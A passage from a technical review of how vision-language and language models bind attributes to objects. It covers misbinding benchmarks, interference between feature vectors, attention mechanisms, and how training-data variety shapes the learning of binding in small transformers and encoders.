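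Counting showed a similar pattern. Accuracy was high for up to about five objects and dropped sharply at six. It was highest when every object had its own colour and shape, and lowest when all were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to the binding problem too, but identical objects have no differing properties to exchange. The difficulty with identical objects is telling them apart, which is closer to working out which patches belong to the same object.

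### A neighbour's colour or an invented one?

When a vision-language model says a blue car is red, it may be reporting the color of a red car beside it, or a color that comes from nothing in the image. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that separates these cases. The test contains 524 images, mostly photographs, with groups of three to six objects of the same kind, such as cars, cups or people. A wrong answer counts as misbinding if it matches another object in the group.

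Gemini 3.5 Flash misbound features on 5.8% of the 9,580 questions and gave an answer that matched no object in the group on another 9.7%. For Qwen3-VL-Plus, the figures were 9.3% and 7.5%. Some questions ask where an object is, and a wrong position nearly always belongs to another object, so misbinding can't be distinguished from other errors on those questions. The 4,261 colour questions are more informative, and Xu and colleagues repeated them with the image cropped closely around the right object.

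| Model | Accuracy, full image | Misbinding, full image | Misbinding, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.9% | 34.3% | 15.2% |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 62.2% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 64.0% | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.6% | 14.6% | 12.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.9% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 74.2% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 71.5% | 7.2% | 9.0% |

Cropping greatly reduced misbinding in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniCPM-V, so the other objects caused many of their errors. It did not reduce misbinding in Gemini 3.5 Flash or Qwen3-VL-Plus. A close crop removes most of the neighbouring objects, so a wrong answer that still matches one of them is often a coincidence. For example, a model may mistake dark blue for black when another car in the group happens to be black. Some apparent misbinding in the full images may therefore be poor colour recognition, especially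 in the two stronger models. Cropping also removes context and changes the scale, which could cause new errors.

About 81% of the misbound answers matched an object right next to the correct one, compared with about 60% expected from a random choice among the other objects. The chance rate is high because most groups had only three objects, so the 81% figure alone overstates the effect of distance.

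Newer models have little trouble with very simple scenes. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 100% on Cui and colleagues' drawings of three objects and 88% on their combined photographs. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, so their results don't show how often those models misbind.

### Do overlapping vectors cause the errors?

A popular explanation is that the objects' vectors interfere with each other. If "red" has the same direction in a square and a circle, the vectors for a red square and a red circle overlap, and the model may mistake one for the other. Savietto and colleagues tested whether this overlap predicts errors in visual search. They showed the model images containing 2 to 40 shapes and asked whether a particular combination, such as a purple heart, was present. To measure overlap, they used the same averaged vectors for 36 coloured shapes that they had used for steering.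 For each image, they took the cosine similarity between the target's vector and the most similar vector among the other objects. They then grouped the images by this similarity and correlated it with the accuracy in each group.

| Model | Correlation when the target was in the image | Correlation when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | −0.90 | −0.83 |
| InternVL2.5 | −0.90 | −0.88 |
| Gemma 3 | −0.97 | −0.69 |

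When the image contained similar objects, the models more often missed a target that was there and more often reported one that wasn't. For instance, a model shown a purple star and a blue heart could report a purple heart.

The correlations are high partly because each group averages over many images, which removes most of the variation between individual answers. A crowded image is also more likely to contain an object similar to the target, so some of the effect may come from the number of objects. The steering experiments show that these vectors affect the model's answers, but not that the overlap between the vectors causes the search errors. To test this, an experimenter would have to reduce the overlap without changing the image and check whether search improved.

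Overlap between colour vectors also predicts models' confidence in a task that doesn't involve binding. Savietto and colleagues showed models several coloured squares and asked which was most similar to another colour. The models' confidence correlated with how clearly one square stood out as the closest match. The correlation was 0.78 to 0.84 when the researchers measured similarity by the colour vectors, but only 0.60 to 0.66 when they used distance on the colour wheel. Overlap may therefore indicate how easily a model confuses two things in general, including colours that don't belong to a shape.

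Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, tested more directly whether the vectors overlap because of shared properties. They recorded Qwen2.5-VL-7B's activations for 16 coloured letters, one per image, and compared each pair. The similarities correlated at 0.93 with those expected from an ideal additive code, in which letters that share a colour or shape are partly similar. They correlated at 0.63 with those expected from an ideal conjunctive code, in which different combinations have nothing in common.

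The result fits a mostly additive code, even though the second figure might suggest a partly conjunctive one. A purely additive code would still correlate at 0.63 with the ideal conjunctive pattern if sharing one property counts as being half as similar as sharing both, because every object is identical to itself in both patterns. If the code also had interaction terms as long as the additive part and as unrelated as possible, the correlations would be about 0.77 with the additive pattern and 0.98 with the conjunctive one. The result is more informative than the separate clusters that Savietto and colleagues found.

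### From overlap to a wrong position

Overlap can cause errors through attention. Suppose an attention head scores how well each object matches a green L, adding 4 for the right colour and 4 for the right letter. The green L scores 8, green Ts and red Ls score 4, and red Ts score 0.

| Other objects | Attention on the green L |
|---|---|
| 4 green Ts or red Ls | 93% |
| 49 green Ts or red Ls | 53% |
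| 49 red Ts | 98% |

Campbell and colleagues found this pattern in visual search. The number of other objects hardly matters if they share nothing with the target, but it matters a lot if they share a property. With a conjunctive code, green Ts and red Ls would score no higher than red Ts, so the head would easily find a green L. Without such a code, if there is no green L, the head returns an average of green Ts and red Ls. This average contains both "green" and "L", so the model could report a green L that isn't there.

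Attention in a real model behaves somewhat like this. When Haputhanthri and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL images in which only some of the other objects shared a property with the target, its attention to the wrong objects went mainly to those that did. This result is observational, so it doesn't establish that the misdirected attention caused the errors.

Interference and a faulty position signal could be parts of the same explanation. The ID retrieval heads find an object by its colour and shape, then copy its position. If half of their attention goes to similar objects, they copy a blend of several positions. The ID selection heads then receive poor information about which objects the prompt has already described, and the feature retrieval heads may attend to the wrong place. In 2025, Assouel and colleagues wrote that it was unclear why shared properties weaken the position signal. The 2026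 version of their paper attributes the weakening to interference while the model retrieves positions.

The evidence is strongest for the two ends of this chain. Campbell and colleagues deliberately varied the images, so we can conclude that shared properties make the tasks harder. Assouel and colleagues removed some of the errors by repairing the position signal. The evidence for the steps in between is correlational, because none of these experiments reduced the overlap or redirected attention and then checked whether the position signal improved.

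The position signal could also go wrong without any such interference. In Xu and colleagues' test, a disproportionate share of the wrong colours came from neighbours. Overlap in colour and shape can't explain this, because the vectors for a red car and a blue car are equally similar whether the cars are side by side or far apart. A blurred position signal could explain it, as could image patches that show parts of two neighbouring cars. The two explanations are therefore compatible, but neither accounts for every error.

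### The cost of shared features

Campbell and colleagues argue that misbinding results from the shared features that let models generalise. A model can apply what it learns about red triangles to other red objects only if it represents them with the same feature for red, and this shared feature also lets one object interfere with another. Savietto and colleagues call this the "curse of generalization", a term they take from Frankland and colleagues.

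Campbell and colleagues infer from this that VLMs must have shared features, since a conjunctive code would cause no interference and therefore no binding problem. The conclusion agrees with the similarity measurements, but it doesn't follow from the errors alone. Even if every patch had a separate unit for each combination, such as "red square" or "blue circle", a model that used information from the wrong patch would still output the wrong colour.

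Shared features do not make misbinding inevitable either, because a model that keeps its objects at separate tokens only has to find the right token. The trade-off is worst when a model compares many similar objects at once. Campbell and colleagues therefore suggest that models examine objects one at a time, as people do, or give each object its own slot.

### Handling objects one at a time

Dividing the image is a simple way to reduce interference. Campbell and colleagues showed models three pairs of coloured shapes, either in one image or in three separate images. GPT-4V's accuracy at listing every object's properties rose from 85% with one image to 100% with three, and its accuracy at judging whether two objects had the same colour or shape rose from 80% to 91%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also judged these relations better with separate images. Separate images may also show each object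 in more detail, so reduced interference may not explain the whole gain.

Haputhanthri and colleagues studied models that point, writing down each object's coordinates before they answer. In Molmo-7B, which was already trained to point, attention moved from object to object along with the coordinates, although the training didn't require this. The match was closest in layer 19. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with that for a later one, the model wrote the later object's coordinates and continued from there, skipping the objects in between. When they substituted the pattern for an earlier object, the model went back to that object but then resumed where it had left off. Attention therefore controls where the model points, and the model also keeps some record of how far it has got.

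They then trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL to answer visual search questions directly and another to list each object's position, shape and colour before answering. The training images had 50 objects and at most one target. The test images had between 1 and 50 copies of the target, using combinations of shape and colour that had not been targets in training. Both versions were almost perfect with one target. With more targets, only the version that listed the objects first remained accurate, even though extra targets should make the task easier.

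Counting gave a similar result. After training on images with up to 10 objects, the pointing version could also count 11 to 15, while the direct version's accuracy fell to zero for larger numbers. Neither version had given a total above 10 in training, which may explain part of the direct version's failure, but the pointing version could count the entries in its own list. On photographs, both versions had trouble even with up to 10 objects, although pointing still helped with larger numbers.

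Campbell and colleagues predicted that training on scenes with many objects would reduce misbinding only by making the model give up shared features, and that it would then generalise worse. The direct version's failure to generalise fits this prediction but doesn't show that its features had become conjunctive. Haputhanthri and colleagues think it relied on statistical regularities in the training images, which it could do whether or not its features were conjunctive.

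After the training in pointing, Qwen2.5-VL also attended much less to the wrong objects and more to the target. Of these studies, this one comes closest to a causal test of interference, because an intervention reduced both the misdirected attention and the errors. But the training also changed much else. Once the model has written "gray F" in its answer, it can find the combination in its own text and no longer has to bind the colour to the letter in the image.

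Prompting a model to proceed this way without training it to do so is less reliable. Xu and colleagues prompted five open models to list the objects from left to right with their colours before answering. Misbinding errors fell from 14.0% to 9.7% of all questions in InternVL3 and from 19.0% to 15.5% in MiniCPM-V. In LLaVA-1.5 they rose slightly, and accuracy dropped from 54% to 32%.

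## What makes a network learn binding that carries over to new combinations?

Further training can change how well a VLM binds attributes to objects, but it is hard to know what a large model had already learned, or from which data. Researchers therefore train small networks from scratch so that they can control which combinations appear in training.

### Learning to follow assignments

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters to find the values of variables in programs. Each program has 16 assignments and a query. If the assignments include k = 2, j = k and w = j, the answer to a query about w is 2, and the model has to follow a chain of three steps to find it. The chains are one to four steps long, and other chains in the program lead to wrong answers.

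For the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the model had learned to favour digits on the first two lines. This shortcut often works, since long chains tend to start early in the program. After step 14,000, accuracy rose again and eventually exceeded 99.9%. Five more runs with different random starting points went through similar phases.

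To see how the final model works, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of a chain and copied activations from the altered program into the original. In the chain b = 8, q = b, z = q, the digit moved in successive layers from the "8" to the "b" on the next line, then to the "q", and then to the query. The activations at these tokens contained the digit and the variable's name in separate subspaces. Swapping only the 10 digit directions changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the 26 name directions did so in 87%.

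The model also bound values to variables in new combinations. Withholding 10% of the variable-digit pairs from training left its accuracy about the same. The model could follow chains of up to 13 steps.

However, the model kept its early position-based shortcut alongside the new mechanism wherever the training data had rewarded it. When the answer was a digit on the first line, the model still sent it almost directly to the end of the program. This caused errors in programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines, but answers from later lines remained accurate.

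The data also affected whether the model learned to follow chains. In early experiments with fewer or shorter distractor chains, models could succeed by choosing the value from the longest chain. Wu and colleagues therefore made long distractor chains common.

### Varying the words

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, varied the training data systematically. Their main task gives the model one example of a pattern and asks it to complete a second example of the same pattern. For instance, the model should complete "cat sun cat, map pen" with "map" (an ABA pattern) and "cat sun sun, map pen" with "pen" (ABB).

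To test whether a model represents the pattern separately from the words, they averaged its activations at the third word over many ABA examples, and did the same for ABB examples. They then subtracted one average from the model's activations on a new prompt and added the other. The flip rate is the share of prompts where this edit produces the other pattern's answer.

| What varied in training | Low variety | Flip rate | High variety | Flip rate |
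|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200 | About 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Number of different words | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of words that occur in only one role | 100% | About 0% | 0% | 98% |

The comparison with 200 examples is less informative because the models failed on new prompts anyway, so there was no general solution to detect. The ten patterns were also longer than the original two, so the number of patterns may not explain the whole difference.

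In the last row, where every word occurred only as A or only as B, models still completed ordinary test prompts almost perfectly. But with a vocabulary of 100 words, they failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles. With a much larger vocabulary, they succeeded on the reversed prompts too, presumably because learning the pattern was then easier than learning a role for each word.

Low variety could delay the general solution rather than prevent it. Models trained with 50 or 100 words first solved the task using statistics about individual words, but their flip rate rose sharply after much longer training.

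### Exchanging binding IDs

Li and Webb's second task is closer to binding colours to shapes. A prompt such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" lists two entities with their attributes and then repeats one entity. The model has to output that entity's attribute, here "tall".

They measured the average activations at the last word when it named the first entity and when it named the second. Exchanging these averages should change the binding ID that the model searches for, so that it answers "friendly" instead. The exchange worked in 100% of cases when words could serve as either entities or attributes in training, but in 44% when each word had the same role throughout. It worked in only 23% of cases after training with five words, but almost always with larger vocabularies.

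The exchange worked for query words that Li and Webb hadn't used to calculate the averages, so the IDs don't depend on particular words. But those words may have been in the model's training data, so the test doesn't show that the model can bind words it wasn't trained on.

The effect of fixed roles can't hold for all language models. Large models have binding IDs even though "Alice" is nearly always an entity in the ordinary text they are trained on. Something else about their training must compensate for this.

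Architecture mattered less than data in these experiments. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that might help with binding, such as the separate projections for queries, keys and values, and the flip rate on the pattern task stayed at 90% to 100%. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no attention, reached 100% on both tasks, though it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer on the pattern task. A high flip rate shows that exchanging averages works in both networks, but they may still compute the answer differently. The MLP also received only very short prompts, so it could learn separate weights for each position.

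### Words missing from training

Architecture may matter more for symbols that a network has never encountered. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, trained MLPs can't distinguish such symbols, while transformers can learn to generalise to them in some tasks. However, in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024), an MLP classified new symbols as the same or different almost perfectly once the task had more than about 4,000 symbols.

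*To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) found, using logic problems, that transformers have their own difficulty with new words. A language model chooses its answer by comparing its final activations with an output vector for each word. If two words never occur in the training data, training does not keep their vectors apart, and a standard penalty on large weights steadily shrinks the difference between them. The vectors become nearly identical, so the model can hardly distinguish two new variables.

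Lazić and colleagues overcame this by using varied data, giving the model a direct way to copy words from its input, and freezing the word vectors or resetting them periodically. They also found the collapse in the Gemma 3 models, which have 99 unused tokens. Varied data can therefore teach a model to bind familiar words in new ways without enabling it to bind new words.

### Replacing word order with images

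A model can rely on position even when the words vary. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) trained a small transformer on lists such as "red circle, green triangle", followed by "the circle is item A, the triangle is item B". The model had to name the item that was red. It learned the task perfectly for lists of up to eight objects, but averaged 37.2% accuracy on longer ones.

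The model had learned to match positions in the list. When asked about red, it found that "red" belonged to the first object. It separately found that "circle" belonged to the first object and passed that position to item A. At the last token, the model then chose the item with the matching position. Probes could barely recover the colour from the circle's token, so the model never joined "red" and "circle" directly.

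Buzeta and colleagues then replaced the first list with images of coloured shapes, which can appear anywhere in the picture, and later returned to text. Now the model copied the colour to the shape's token and used the colour or the shape, rather than a number, to find the item. As a control, they widened the range of positions in the text by putting filler tokens, which attention could not read, between the objects.

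| Training | Accuracy on longer lists |
|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% |
| Text with filler | 57.5% |
| Images, then text | 69.5% |
| Images, then text with filler | 83.6% |

The images may account for only part of the rise from 37.2% to 69.5%. According to the paper's appendix, the training with images started from a model that had already been trained with filler, so 57.5% is the fairer baseline. Before the images, this model was also trained to name a shape from its colour and a colour from its shape. That task directly rewards joining the two, and the comparison includes no model trained on it without the images.

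The researchers also compared three released Qwen language models with their VLM counterparts, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used the patching test from Gur-Arieh and colleagues to measure how much each model relied on content relative to position. The ratio was higher in the VLM in every pair, rising from 1.38 to 1.50 in Qwen 2, from 1.22 to 1.28 in Qwen 2.5 and from 1.82 to 2.46 in Qwen 3. On a text-only retrieval task, accuracy was 62.6% for Qwen3-8B and 76.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The models in each pair may differ in other parts of their training, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of images. All the ratios are above 1, so even the text-only Qwen models relied more on content than position, unlike the small text-only model.

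Li and Webb's "symbolic" binding IDs may be the same kind of signal as the "positional" one in this study. In "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", a model could label the query "second pair" and retrieve the attribute there. Swapping the labels would flip the answer for any words, yet the model might still fail on a longer list. Varying the words makes a label independent of them, but not of position. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) similarly links whether a model learns a positional shortcut or a general mechanism to the variety of distances in the training data.

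### Testing on objects that never appeared

The language models above keep entities and attributes at separate tokens, while CLIP encodes a whole scene in one vector. In their study of how embedding models bind concepts, Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of encoders from scratch to test whether a single vector can support binding for new objects.

One encoder turned a scene with up to two objects into a vector, and the other encoded a query that named either one property or a whole object. As with CLIP, training made the vectors of matching scenes and queries more similar. Both encoders received lists of symbols, so neither had to recognise shapes in images.

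The researchers trained the encoders on scenes with 10% to 90% of all possible objects, then tested them on scenes made entirely of the remaining objects. To pass, a model had to score the objects in the scene higher than objects made by swapping their properties. For example, if the scene had a red square and a blue circle, neither of which had appeared in training, the wrong answers included a blue square.

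Models learned to recognise the separate properties of held-out objects early, but had to train on a larger share of the possible objects to recognise the held-out objects themselves. With 400 possible objects, they needed about 50% of them in training. With 2,500, about 30% was enough. With 125,000, accuracy was below chance at 30% and nearly perfect at 40%. The two larger sets therefore required a smaller share than the smallest set but many more objects, about 750 and up to 50,000 compared with about 200.

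The jump with 125,000 objects is striking, but the case with 2,500 objects is a stricter test of new pairings. Each of the 125,000 objects has three properties with 50 possible values each, so any two values of different properties occur together in 50 objects. If the researchers chose the training objects at random, practically every pair of values was in the training data even at 30% coverage. A model could then learn a code for each of the 7,500 pairs, which is enough to tell apart any scenes with two objects. In the case with 2,500 objects, each object has only two properties, so a held-out object is a pair that never occurred in training.

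The training also differed from CLIP's by deliberately including wrong answers in which objects had swapped properties, which ordinary captions rarely provide. The experiment shows that high coverage can be enough when training rewards binding, but it doesn't show that more coverage alone would fix CLIP.

### Why multiplication helps

Uselis and colleagues then looked for a formula that predicts a scene's vector from its properties. Let the first object have colour c₁ and shape s₁, and the second have c₂ and s₂. The additive formula is

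A = u(c₁) + u(s₁) + u(c₂) + u(s₂)

The two alternatives add products to it:

Per-object products: A + v₁(c₁) ∘ v₁(s₁) + v₂(c₂) ∘ v₂(s₂)

Global product: A + v₁(c₁) ∘ v₁(s₁) ∘ v₂(c₂) ∘ v₂(s₂)

Here ∘ multiplies vectors entry by entry. Each property has one vector u, which is the same for both objects, and two other vectors, v₁ for the first object and v₂ for the second.

All three formulas predicted the separate properties of held-out objects well. The additive formula failed to identify the objects, because A stays the same when two objects swap colours. Adding products solved this, and the global product worked best, especially when there were more possible objects.

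Products can also handle a new combination. To see why, suppose each v is a single number, the same for both objects, with blue = 1, red = 3, circle = 2 and square = 4.

| | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2 | 4 |
| Red | 6 | 12 |

If the red square is missing from training, the products for the other three combinations still determine its value, 6 × 4 / 2 = 12. A code with an unrelated value for every combination couldn't be used to infer the missing value. Summing the products for each object also preserves which color goes with which shape. A red square and a blue circle give 12 + 2 = 14, while a red circle and a blue square give 6 + 4 = 10.

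The global product distinguishes the two scenes only if it uses different numbers for the first and second objects. If both objects use the numbers above, both scenes give 24, since 12 × 2 equals 6 × 4. If every v₂ is 1, the product is 12 when the red square comes first and 6 when the red circle does. The formula therefore depends on the order of the objects, and its success doesn't show that the encoder multiplies each colour only by the shape of the same object.

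Across about 500 models, those that recognised held-out objects better also fitted the global product better. This is a correlation, so the multiplicative structure might not be what makes the models generalise. The main results also held when the scene encoder received pictures of coloured squares with coloured borders, even when the squares overlapped and the pictures were noisy. Pretrained CLIP doesn't fit a formula of this kind.

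### General features and binding together

The product formulas still contain u(red), which is the same vector for every red object. If the products lie mostly along other directions, a later layer can read the colour from u(red) and the pairing from the products. Changing blue to red also changes the products, so the code isn't strictly additive, but the products change by a rule that extends to new objects.

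The paired encoders recognised both the properties and the pairings of objects they had never encountered, so networks don't always face the trade-off between general features and binding that Campbell and colleagues predicted. But the scenes had at most two objects, so the encoders may still confuse objects in crowded scenes.

### Which kind of variety?

All four studies find that training data affect how a network binds, but the kind of variety differs. Wu and colleagues needed enough competing chains that simple shortcuts failed. Li and Webb varied the words and their roles, Buzeta and colleagues changed the layout by adding images, and Uselis and colleagues varied the share of possible combinations in the training data.

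These results are consistent with a network learning to ignore whatever varies in training without affecting the answer. Wu and colleagues' model handled new variable-digit pairs but kept its first-line shortcut, because its training included many pairs but only one program length. Buzeta and colleagues' text-only model handled shuffled colours and shapes, but its training never required a label for a ninth object. So a larger dataset won't necessarily help if it repeats the same regularity.

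Training on more values of one property may also help models generalise to new combinations. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) describes an experiment by del Rio and colleagues in which models generalised better to new combinations when the training data had more colours. This agrees with Uselis and colleagues' finding that models need to see a smaller share of the objects in training when the full set is larger.

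### From small models to large ones

Small models can show that certain data are enough to produce a mechanism, but a large model may solve the same task differently. Li and Webb's small models recognised the ABA or ABB pattern using attention heads like those in large language models, but applied it by rotating the activations at the last token. Large language models apply the pattern using two further kinds of attention head.

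Size also affects the order in which a network learns. With 50 words, Li and Webb compared their usual 12-layer transformer (86 million parameters) with a 2-layer one (half a million). When the small network first became accurate, its flip rate was already 96%. The larger one became accurate much sooner, but its flip rate was then 0% and took about 6.5 times as many training steps to rise. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut. Large models may therefore have more capacity for shortcuts, in which case a small model's clean solution would be a poor guide to what a large model learns.

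Pretrained language models also differ in how many pairs they can recall. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave models lists of pairs and measured how many pairs it took for recall to fall halfway from its one-pair level to chance. This threshold was between 3 and 6 pairs for five Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In the newer Qwen2.5 family, it rose from 3 at 0.5 billion parameters to at least 24, the most tested, at 3 billion, but was 16 at 7 billion. Across all the models tested, the median was 3 for those trained with older methods and 16 for those trained with newer ones. A finer test of models with up to 3 billion parameters found a clear effect of size but not of training method, although only three of the models compared were trained with newer methods.

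By contrast, a transformer with only 5 million parameters learned to handle about four pairs when Ravulapalli and Chadha trained it on this task alone. That is close to the threshold of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, although the two measures differ. Pythia learned to bind as a by-product of predicting ordinary text.
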